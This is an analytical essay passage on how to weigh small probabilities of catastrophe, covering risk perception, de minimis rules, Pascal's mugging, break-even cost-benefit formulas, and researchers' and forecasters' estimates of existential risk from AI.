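Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that American spending on airport security after September 11 was disproportionate to the risk it removed, and they note that screeners routinely failed to find weapons in numerous tests. Airport delays may also have led some people to drive instead, which is far more dangerous than flying. They call the Iraq War arguably the worst recent overreaction, with costs orders of magnitude higher than those of the attacks.

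But a precaution can only prevent future attacks, so the cost of past ones is the wrong standard for judging it. Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion a year. If it guards against an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, it pays for itself by cutting the annual chance of an attack by one percentage point. If the attack would do $5 billion of damage, the programme has to cut the chance by 20 points. To show that the programme is wasteful, a critic must therefore estimate both the damage and the reduction in the chance.

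The reduction is very hard to estimate for terrorism, because attackers respond to defences. A screener who misses many weapons may still deter someone who can't risk being caught, and a year without attacks could mean either that security was effective or that there was little threat. But attackers deterred by airport security may choose another target, which would make the benefit to the country smaller than the benefit to airports. Missing weapons in tests is evidence of poor screening, but it doesn't establish how much the whole programme was worth.

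Security may also be worth paying for because it reduces fear. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) compares airport screening to the sound of police horses at night, which reassures people more than a patrol car does, even if the car catches more criminals. Sunstein had argued earlier that fear is a real harm, and that governments may reasonably spend money to reduce it if information doesn't calm people. This is a sensible reply to the charge of waste, but governments could use it to justify almost any popular measure unless someone checks that the public does feel safer. Visible precautions can also remind people of the danger and frighten them more.

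### Fear as an expression of values

Critics such as the legal scholar Dan Kahan hold that fear expresses people's values, so people who disagree with experts about a danger are not necessarily mistaken. Paul Slovic had already argued that the public has its own rational way of judging risk. Experts mostly count expected deaths, while ordinary people also care whether those at risk chose the risk, whether they can control it and whether it falls unfairly on some of them.

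Sunstein accepts that these concerns are legitimate but doubts that they explain most disagreements with experts. He cites experiments by Peter Sandman and co-authors, who compared nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, with radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into basements and provokes very little. People responded the same way to a 1-in-100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1-in-1,000,000 risk. Outrage affected how threatened they felt and how much they intended to do nearly as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

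These results support Sunstein's critics at least as much as they support him. Someone who objects to a company exposing them to radiation without their consent may object just as strongly at either level of risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, in an amount that depends little on the odds. The shock experiments are harder to explain by values, since nobody had wronged the participants and only their own comfort was at stake. Values plausibly explain public anger about hazardous waste, but they probably don't account for all the insensitivity to probability that psychologists have found.

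### What tips a person from indifference to alarm

Whether people ignore a danger depends on more than its probability. Sunstein cites a study in which researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 1 in 4,000,000 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Yet the median law student in his own experiment would pay $25 to remove a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of cancer from tap water, and $100 after reading a vivid description of the cancer. The car risk is smaller per trip, but over 40,000 trips, or two a day for about 55 years, it adds up to 1%, ten thousand times the cancer risk. A car trip is familiar and feels under the driver's control, while the cancer is easy to dread.

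Vividness, outrage and recent examples all push people towards alarm. Having to think about the burdens of a precaution can push them the other way. Sunstein reports a study in which frequent travellers were willing to pay less and wait less than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster, presumably because they would face the delays so often.

The threshold view is largely compatible with Sunstein's, and Sunstein cites the split in insurance bids as evidence that people sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe". If worry lowers the threshold, as Robinson and Botzen's data suggest, a frightening enough image could make a person act on almost any probability above zero.

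The views differ over how to reassure someone who is already afraid. If a threshold governs the person's behaviour, credible evidence that the probability is below it should be enough, whereas a person who is neglecting probability will be reassured only if the danger is removed completely. Sandman's experiments support something in between, since comparisons with everyday risks reduced the effect of outrage but left it nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference in risk. People also pay extra to remove a risk entirely, as in Zeckhauser's Russian roulette example. This gives a politician who faces a frightened public a reason to promise that a disaster will never happen again, even when the money required would save more lives elsewhere.

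## The view that some small probabilities may reasonably be ignored

People can imagine far more disasters than anyone could investigate, let alone prevent, so no government can promise that none will happen. Some writers conclude that it is reasonable to ignore the least likely ones. They argue that learning about a remote danger can take more time and money than the knowledge is worth. They also argue that if every tiny chance of a vast loss counts in full, anyone who can describe a large enough loss can dictate what other people do.

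### The cost of finding out

Kunreuther and Pauly argue that ignoring a rare event can be rational because the effort of learning about it sets a threshold for considering it. In *Ignoring Disaster* (2001), an earlier draft of their 2004 paper, a homeowner knows how much damage a disaster would do, but not how likely it is or what insurers charge. She can learn both by searching, which takes a fixed amount of time, money or worry. She can ignore insurance, search and then decide, or buy from the first insurer she contacts. She searches only if searching has the highest expected utility of the three.

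Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage, and a cautious homeowner would pay up to twice the expected loss for full cover. Insurers charge 1.3 times the expected loss, so buying a policy leaves her better off by 0.7 times the expected loss. Searching takes an afternoon, which she values at $50. If she guesses that the annual chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 and the gain from a policy is $70, so she should search. If she guesses 1 in 10,000, the gain is only $7 and she should not. Ignoring the option of buying without a search, her threshold is 1 in 1,400. A suspicion can put her above it. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that her house stands on a 100-year flood plain, searching is worth at least $70.

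This threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If a $10 million study could show a government how to avoid a tenth of the expected loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe, the study would be worth its price if the chance of the catastrophe were above 1 in 100,000. A government can also study a risk once on behalf of millions of households, which supports Sunstein's position that individuals may ignore some small risks but regulators should not.

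The effort of finding out the odds can't easily explain the insurance experiments in which people knew the odds and still bid nothing, unless merely thinking about a disaster counts as a burden, as Kunreuther and Pauly allow. It also gives an official little reason to ignore a 3% forecast, because the forecasters have already estimated the probability. The official may still have to decide whether to believe them, but that effort is trivial compared with the possible loss.

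### Pascal's mugging

The philosophical argument starts from cases in which maximizing expected value seems absurd, though in other cases it seems reasonable. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introductory article on ethics, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and choosing it looks like a sensible gamble.

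Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a harder choice. A donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain by preventing malaria or fund research on a mythical substance. The research has a 1 in 10^18 chance of leading to a future with 10^27 happy lives. Its expected value is a billion lives, a million times that of preventing malaria, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 story "Pascal's mugging" shows how someone could exploit this way of reasoning. In the version told in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But if there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he isn't, giving up the wallet gains Pascal 1,000 happy days in expectation. If Pascal thinks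 the chance is lower still, the stranger can promise more. Pascal might answer that bigger promises are harder to believe, but this protects him only if the probability he assigns to them falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) recounts a version of Pascal's Mugging that involves a catastrophe. A man in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery is working on a vaccine and needs £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. If Pascal gives this story one chance in a billion, buying the pint saves eight lives in expectation, at a price of only £2. Another customer could then invent something worse and ask for more, and a ministry that reasoned like this would end up obeying whoever invented the worst catastrophe.

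### Setting small probabilities to zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when they make decisions, however much is at stake. This is a de minimis rule, which permits people to deliberately ignore any risk below a stated probability. Monton's reason is that in cases like the mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no benefit.

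The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in the eighteenth century to deal with a puzzle called the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with each further toss. A half chance of $2 adds $1 to the expected prize, a quarter chance of $4 adds another $1, and so on forever. The expected prize is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If the player ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 2 quadrillion, the game is worth about $50.

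That figure is Monton's own threshold. Kosonen reports it along with two much older ones, from the French naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet.

| Proposer | Threshold | Reason for choosing it | How many times larger a 1% chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore | 100 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's | About 1,450 |
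| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row from a fair coin | 20 trillion |

### Dividing one risk into many

A de minimis rule can give different answers depending on how finely a person divides the possible outcomes. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid that causes human extinction between 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. Any catastrophe becomes negligible if each hour in which it might happen counts as a separate outcome, even when the total risk is high.

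Any numerical limit below which a risk may be ignored, including those that regulators use, needs a specified time period. Buffon's threshold, a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, is easy to put out of mind, but the same chance every day comes to 3.6% over a year. A man who ignored it every day would never see a reason to make a will. Spread evenly over every day from 2026 to 2100, the 3% forecast for AI comes to about 1 in 890,000 a day, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's.

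Kunreuther and Pauly recommend selling homeowners a single policy that covers floods, earthquakes and other perils. Homeowners care about losing the house, whatever destroys it, and the combined chance of loss may be high enough to deserve attention even when the chance from each peril alone is not.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a more general solution called tail discounting. A person ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extreme ends. An outcome is at the bad end if the chance of getting something at least that bad is no higher than the threshold, and likewise for the good end. Dividing a catastrophe into hours then makes little difference, because the probabilities of all the bad hours still add up. With Buffon's threshold, a person facing a 3% chance of extinction would ignore at most 0.01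 percentage points of it.

Kosonen finds tail discounting more plausible than ignoring each unlikely outcome separately. She adds that someone who used it might have to take even a very improbable extinction seriously, because extinction is not at the extreme end of the ranking if there is an appreciable chance of a worse future, such as one full of suffering. But Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure of this sort leads either to the extreme gambles it should prevent or to circular preferences.

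### Ignored risks that add up

Small risks to different people can also add up to a large one. In one of Kosonen's examples, somebody fires a gun into the air at a celebration with 20,000 people. The falling bullet has a 1 in 25,000 chance of hitting any given person, and so an 80% chance of hitting somebody. Yet by Buffon's threshold, each person can ignore the danger and enjoy the excitement, so the shot seems good for everyone.

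A defender of the rule can reply that whoever fires the gun should consider the risk to the crowd as a whole. That gives the right answer here, but it means abandoning the attractive principle that a choice which is better for every individual is better overall.

Replying is harder when different people make the decisions. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many separate defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there were 100,000 operators and each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, they would almost certainly succeed together. An operator who ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000 will not make the small sacrifice needed to try, and if none of them do, the asteroid hits. A defender of the rule could say that each operator should consider what the whole group can achieve. But then whether an operator should try depends on how many others there are,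 even if they are far away and have no contact with one another, and a lone operator with the same equipment would have no reason to try.

### Why any threshold seems arbitrary

Beckstead and Thomas consider ignoring probabilities below 0.00001. A 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently enormous benefit would still be better than the certainty of any ordinary benefit, while a chance just under the threshold would be worth nothing. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in probability matters so much. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one. The official who responds identically to 3% and 0.03% makes the same kind of error at higher probabilities.

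Monton accepts that no single threshold is right for everyone, though he thinks some, such as 1 in 2, would be irrational. Kosonen suggests that the problem might be smaller if the boundary were vague, like the height at which a person becomes tall. A vague boundary removes the sudden jump but still leaves the long-odds gambles whose probabilities are clearly above it.

Beckstead and Thomas's paradox shows why no theory can escape this kind of problem completely. In it, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.998, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than one in 10^21 chance of getting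 10^50,000 years, and dies soon afterwards.

Beckstead and Thomas consider all three possible responses unattractive. "Reckless" people always accept a minute extra risk in exchange for a vast improvement. "Timid" people at some point refuse such a trade. Anyone else has to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A de minimis rule is a form of timidity, but it still allows many reckless trades before the probability falls below the threshold. Under Buffon's threshold, the dying person should accept 9,205 trades and refuse the next one, by which point they have exchanged a certain year of life for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a longer life. Under Monton's threshold, the person should accept about 35,000 trades.

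Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter, so that the mugger can't make a promise or threat large enough to make up for its small probability. But near such a limit, further suffering hardly counts. Beckstead and Thomas show that a chance of one extra enjoyable day for one person could then outweigh an equal chance that an astronomically larger number of people suffer for a year.

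Kosonen thinks that perhaps the most serious problem for de minimis rules is the money pump, a series of choices in which a person pays for something that was available for free. She illustrates it with a lottery while arguing against a closely related view. Suppose a woman has a ticket that pays a modest prize if she guesses at least five of seven numbers. Another ticket pays a fortune, but only if she guesses all seven, and she treats the chance of that as zero. If she gets five right, getting all seven will no longer seem so unlikely, and she will want to swap tickets. She foresees this, but because she now thinks the other ticket is worthless, she pays to make sure that nobody offers her the swap, although she could have turned it down for free.

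Kosonen examines several ways for defenders of discounting to avoid such losses and finds none that fully works, but she also shows that people who give full weight to every tiny probability can be money-pumped too. The objections are therefore a reason to distrust any precise de minimis rule, but a person can accept them and still refuse to pay the mugger.

### Probabilities of 1% to 10%

None of this gives an official good grounds for ignoring a 1% to 10% chance of catastrophe. Kosonen compares the thresholds with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Both estimates are hundreds of times higher than Buffon's threshold, the highest in the table. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance from AI, which Kosonen calls very conservative, is ten times higher. The rule matters more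 for asteroids and comets, where Ord's estimate is 1 in 1,000,000. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a chance that small, but Monton would not.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, likewise considers Pascal's mugging a reasonable worry in general but not really relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". An official might still doubt that the estimates mean anything, or think that a particular precaution costs too much, but those objections need evidence that Pascal's mugging doesn't provide.

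The rule might still apply to the difference one person can make, which may be tiny even when the risk is large. Kosonen assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and that $1 billion of safety work would cut it by a hundredth. A donor who gives $10,000 then lowers the chance by 1 in 10 billion, which Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. If a government accepted the 3% forecast and spent the full $1 billion with the same proportional effect, it would lower the chance by about 1 in 3,300, which is above every threshold in the table. The assumed effect of the money is little more than a guess, but it would have to be less than a third as large before the government could ignore the reduction, even by Buffon's threshold.

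## The view that a modest chance of catastrophe is enough to act on

A person can refuse Pascal's mugger and still believe that large stakes justify acting on small probabilities. Price states this as a safety rule: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks the rule is obvious but easy to forget, and suggests that the slogan "Big bang, low bar" might help people remember it, as "correlation is not causation" does in statistics.

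Price's main example is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI was already causing harm. He objects that the editors dismissed the fears of leading AI researchers without anything like the evidence needed for such confidence, though he doesn't argue that the danger is real. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would do far more harm than wrongly investigating one, so he puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the risk. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing heart attacks, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

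Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The comparison is hard to apply because AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight. It also doesn't account for the cost of reaching that level of safety. An official could use Price's rule to decide which dangers deserve attention, but not which precautions to fund.

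### The break-even probability

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution that costs C and removes a share r of the risk saves r × p × L in expectation, and is worth buying if that is more than C. Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk that everyone in the United States dies. Valuing 330 million lives at $13 million each puts the loss, L, at about $4.3 quadrillion. The precaution is then worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above p*, which is about 1 in 43,000. The 3% forecast for AI is nearly 1,300 times that threshold.

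The $13 million is slightly out of date. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which lowers p* to about 1 in 47,000. Sunstein explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that such figures come mostly from studies of how much extra money people want for accepting small risks of death. If workers each want $1,420 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk, then 10,000 of them together want $14.2 million for one expected death. The figure doesn't apply to large risks, because it would imply that an average American would pay $142,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than most people earn in a year.

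The probability also has to cover the same period as the cost. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average, and compares the annual cost of protection with the annual average. If the $10 billion in the AI example were an annual cost, it should likewise be compared with the annual risk from AI. Spreading the 3% evenly to 2100 gives an annual risk of about 0.04%, which is still about 18 times the break-even probability.

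The result is much more sensitive to C and r than to the exact value of a life:

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 1 in 43,000 |
| $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 4,300 |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 0.23% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 2.3% |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | Over 100% |

Two officials who both accept the 3% forecast could therefore disagree about what to do. One may be considering a $10 billion research programme that would remove a tenth of the risk. The other may be considering a trillion-dollar restriction that rival countries would ignore, and would reject it even if the catastrophe were certain. Arguing about whether 3% is too high would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much each policy would cost and how much risk it would remove.

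### Precautions that carry their own risk

A precaution may also have a probability q of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it guards against. It is then worth buying only if p is greater than p* + q/r. Because q is divided by r, even a small q matters. If the $10 billion precaution has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 43,000 to just over 1%. If q is 0.3%, the break-even probability is about 3% and the case for acting on the AI forecast disappears. Someone who says that slowing AI development would give China the lead is making a claim about q and need not dispute p.

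In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense. But he rejects any general rule of precaution, because there are risks on every side and a person who tried to avoid them all could neither act nor stay put. Later, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower rule of taking precautions against the worst case when it is catastrophic. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, so expected losses can't be compared.

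The first two reasons are about correcting a bias towards delay, and they don't change the arithmetic. The third is more radical, but it doesn't solve the problem that precautions carry risks too. If nobody can assign a probability to the disaster, it may be just as hard to assign one to the disaster that the precaution might cause.

Avoiding a risk can also mean giving up benefits, including lives that would have been saved. Slides by the economist Jones (2025) summarise his work on how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He finds that they should accept as much as 33% if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, but 2% or less if it loses its value faster, since a rich person gains little from another television and has a lot to lose by dying. If AI also halved mortality by curing diseases such as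 cancer, even people in the second case would accept a risk of about 25%. He reasons that people care about their total risk of death, not whether they die from cancer or AI. That may be right for a person weighing their own survival, but it leaves out everyone who would have been born later, who would lose much more from extinction than from a delay in curing cancer.

### What current spending implies

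The American judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), which covered asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, worked backwards from annual spending on a risk to the probability that would justify it. He calculated that probability by dividing the spending by the loss if the catastrophe happened. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, the government is spending too little. The magazine *Reason* reported his figures for a plague that kills 100 million Americans. He put the loss at $1 quadrillion, and the government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent it, which made sense only if the annual chance was about 1 in 500,000.

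Posner's strongest example in *Catastrophe* was asteroids. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), an often scathing review of the book, gives the calculation. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. The world was spending about $4 million a year to find and avoid asteroids, which would equal the expected annual loss only if the annual probability of such an impact were about 1 in 750 million. The estimated probability was 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher.

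The method is the break-even formula with r set to 1, as though current spending removed the whole risk. Parson shows that the best amount to spend depends on how effective the spending is. If each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by a%, the best amount is a × p × L rather than p × L. If nothing anyone can do affects the probability, a is zero, and so is the right amount to spend, however terrible the disaster. Parson still finds the conclusion about asteroids persuasive because, with a 3,000-fold difference, spending would have to be almost useless before $4 million a year was enough.

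Posner's valuation of lives is harder to defend. He cut the value of a life about a hundredfold when the probability of death was below 1 in a million, partly because people tend to ignore risks that small. So he valued human extinction from a ten-kilometre asteroid at only $600 trillion, a fifth of the loss from a smaller asteroid that would leave most people alive. This amounts to rounding the probability to zero, but the discount is less visible because he applied it to the loss (L) instead of the probability (p). A normal value of life would, however, have strengthened his argument that governments do too little.

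### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. In his model, people care only about their own lives, which are valued at $10 million each, and they face a one-time 1% chance of extinction ten years from now. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and unlimited spending could remove half.

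With these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2% and the other uncertain figures varied too. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

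These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. He estimates that removing a 1% risk entirely would be worth about $100,000 a person, or 5% to 10% of income a year over 10 to 20 years. Yet in the main case people pay 15.8% of income a year for ten years, or about $134,000 each, to remove only a third of that risk, a reduction worth about $33,000. The model appears to include only one year of lost consumption instead of all ten. Including all ten would reduce the recommended spending in the main case to zero.

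A 1% chance of extinction may still be large enough to act on, because Jones assumes that spending does very little to reduce the risk. At the rate he uses, $10 billion would remove about 0.012% of the risk, compared with the 10% assumed in the worked example, and the break-even probability would be about 1.9% instead of 1 in 43,000. He may be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, since the cheapest and most useful work usually comes first and his formula treats early spending as hardly more effective than later spending. But nobody has measured the effect of such spending, and even a government that accepted the 1% estimate would need to know how much its money would reduce the risk.

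### Fat tails and inflated stakes

All of these calculations put a limit on the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that losses from climate change may have no such limit, because the distribution of possible outcomes has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and each loss ten times as large is a fifth as likely. The first possibility adds $10 billion to the expected loss, the next adds $20 billion, the next $40 billion, and the total grows without limit. The expected loss then depends mostly on the least likely and least understood outcomes, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

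The science journalist Ronald Bailey gives an account of the argument in a book quoted by Econlib. Climate scientists thought that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming, and that more than 6°C was very unlikely, though not impossible. Weitzman described scenarios with a 5% chance of 10°C of warming by 2200 and a 1% chance of 20°C.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem would justify spending far too much on tiny risks. According to Bailey's *How Much Should We Pay to Avoid the Tiny Risk*, Nordhaus showed that it implies a willingness to pay $10 trillion to prevent a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. If the strike killed all 8 billion people alive and each life was worth $13 million, the expected loss would be only about $1 million. Bailey adds that people don't spend such sums, citing the $4 million a year that was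 spent on asteroids. Nordhaus's example is convincing without this evidence, which is weak because Posner used the same $4 million to show that people spend too little.

Nordhaus also tested the idea in a climate model. Bet On It's *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* reports that even with every physical and damage setting at an extreme value, humanity had eighty years to cut emissions to zero and avoid disaster. This is a good reply about climate change, where governments can watch the temperature and respond, but it wouldn't help with an engineered virus that spread in weeks.

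Bailey asks why nobody has applied the dismal theorem to the chance that bad government policy wrecks civilisation. The challenge is fair, because if the expected loss is unlimited whether or not a government acts, comparing the losses gives no guidance.

Even a limited loss is easy to inflate. Counting a trillion future people in the worked example lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 43,000 to about 1 in 130 million. Parson makes a similar complaint about Posner's analysis of the Brookhaven particle collider in New York State, which some people feared might turn the Earth into a dense ball of "strange matter". Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million and the expected loss from a catastrophe at $500 million, so the risk made it a bad investment. But his probability, 1 in 10 million a year, was a guess between two official upper limits. Using the lower of these limits,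 which came from CERN, the European physics laboratory, reduces the expected loss to $10 million. Parson concludes that anyone can reverse the result by defensibly changing the numbers.

For a risk of a few percent, however, the case for acting doesn't depend on enormous stakes. If the chance of disaster is 3%, a $10 billion precaution that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even when the loss is $3.3 trillion, or about 260,000 deaths. An official who thinks talk of extinction is overblown, but accepts a 3% chance of a disaster on that scale, should still buy the precaution. The share of the risk removed is easier to exaggerate than the stakes, because everyone who sells a safeguard has a reason to overstate how well it works, and the disaster that would test the claim may never happen.

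### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some experts think the chance of a particular catastrophe is far below any break-even probability. The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World* quotes the physicist Gary Feldman, who answered Posner by saying that risk-benefit analysis is useful only if the risk is not zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why an outsider should hesitate to take such an answer at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may not be sound, and the full probability has to allow for that:

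P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

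The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Experts make mistakes even when they know lives depend on the answer. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

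The safety case for the Brookhaven collider also had a flaw. It relied on the Earth and the Moon having survived billions of years of natural collisions in space. But even if such collisions did destroy planets, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so they would see the same record. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for the flaw, the estimated risk fell, so the mistake was harmless in this case.

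The argument is weakest in its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what number to use. If it is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 1,000, the possibility of error only doubles the original estimate, to two in a billion. A flaw in a proof that something is safe leaves people with whatever they would have believed without the proof, rather than giving them evidence of danger. For a new kind of physics experiment, they may have very little to go on.

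Ord and colleagues answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe a way for a dropped pencil to end the world, they reply, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also recommend finding several independent arguments for safety. A later study did this to address the fear that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole. It argued that such a black hole would evaporate, that if it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and that if it did neither, similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed.

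This reasoning substantially raises only very low estimates. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn a 10% risk into 10.001%. It is therefore a good reply to someone who is sure that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below one in a million, and it supports Price's demand that people who dismiss such dangers allow for being wrong. It gives little reason to raise a forecast of 3%, because an error in a forecast that size could easily mean that the true risk is lower.

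## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe are good enough to act on

AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, range from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). An official who wants to compare the chance with a break-even probability has to decide which estimate to use, if any. The best-known estimates also cover different events and periods, so two figures that appear to conflict may be compatible.

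### Who estimated what

The research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading venues took part. In one question, participants estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

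AI Impacts collected the next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. The question has no deadline and covers both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

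The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the source of the 3% forecast, did ask about extinction alone, and by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers say that experts and superforecasters debated from June to October, with money offered for persuading others, and that few changed their minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind and give the spread of answers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Three-quarters of them gave 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph.

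Some well-known individuals put the near-term risk much higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If each estimate is spread evenly over the years it covers, his annual figure is about 25 times that of the tournament's experts.

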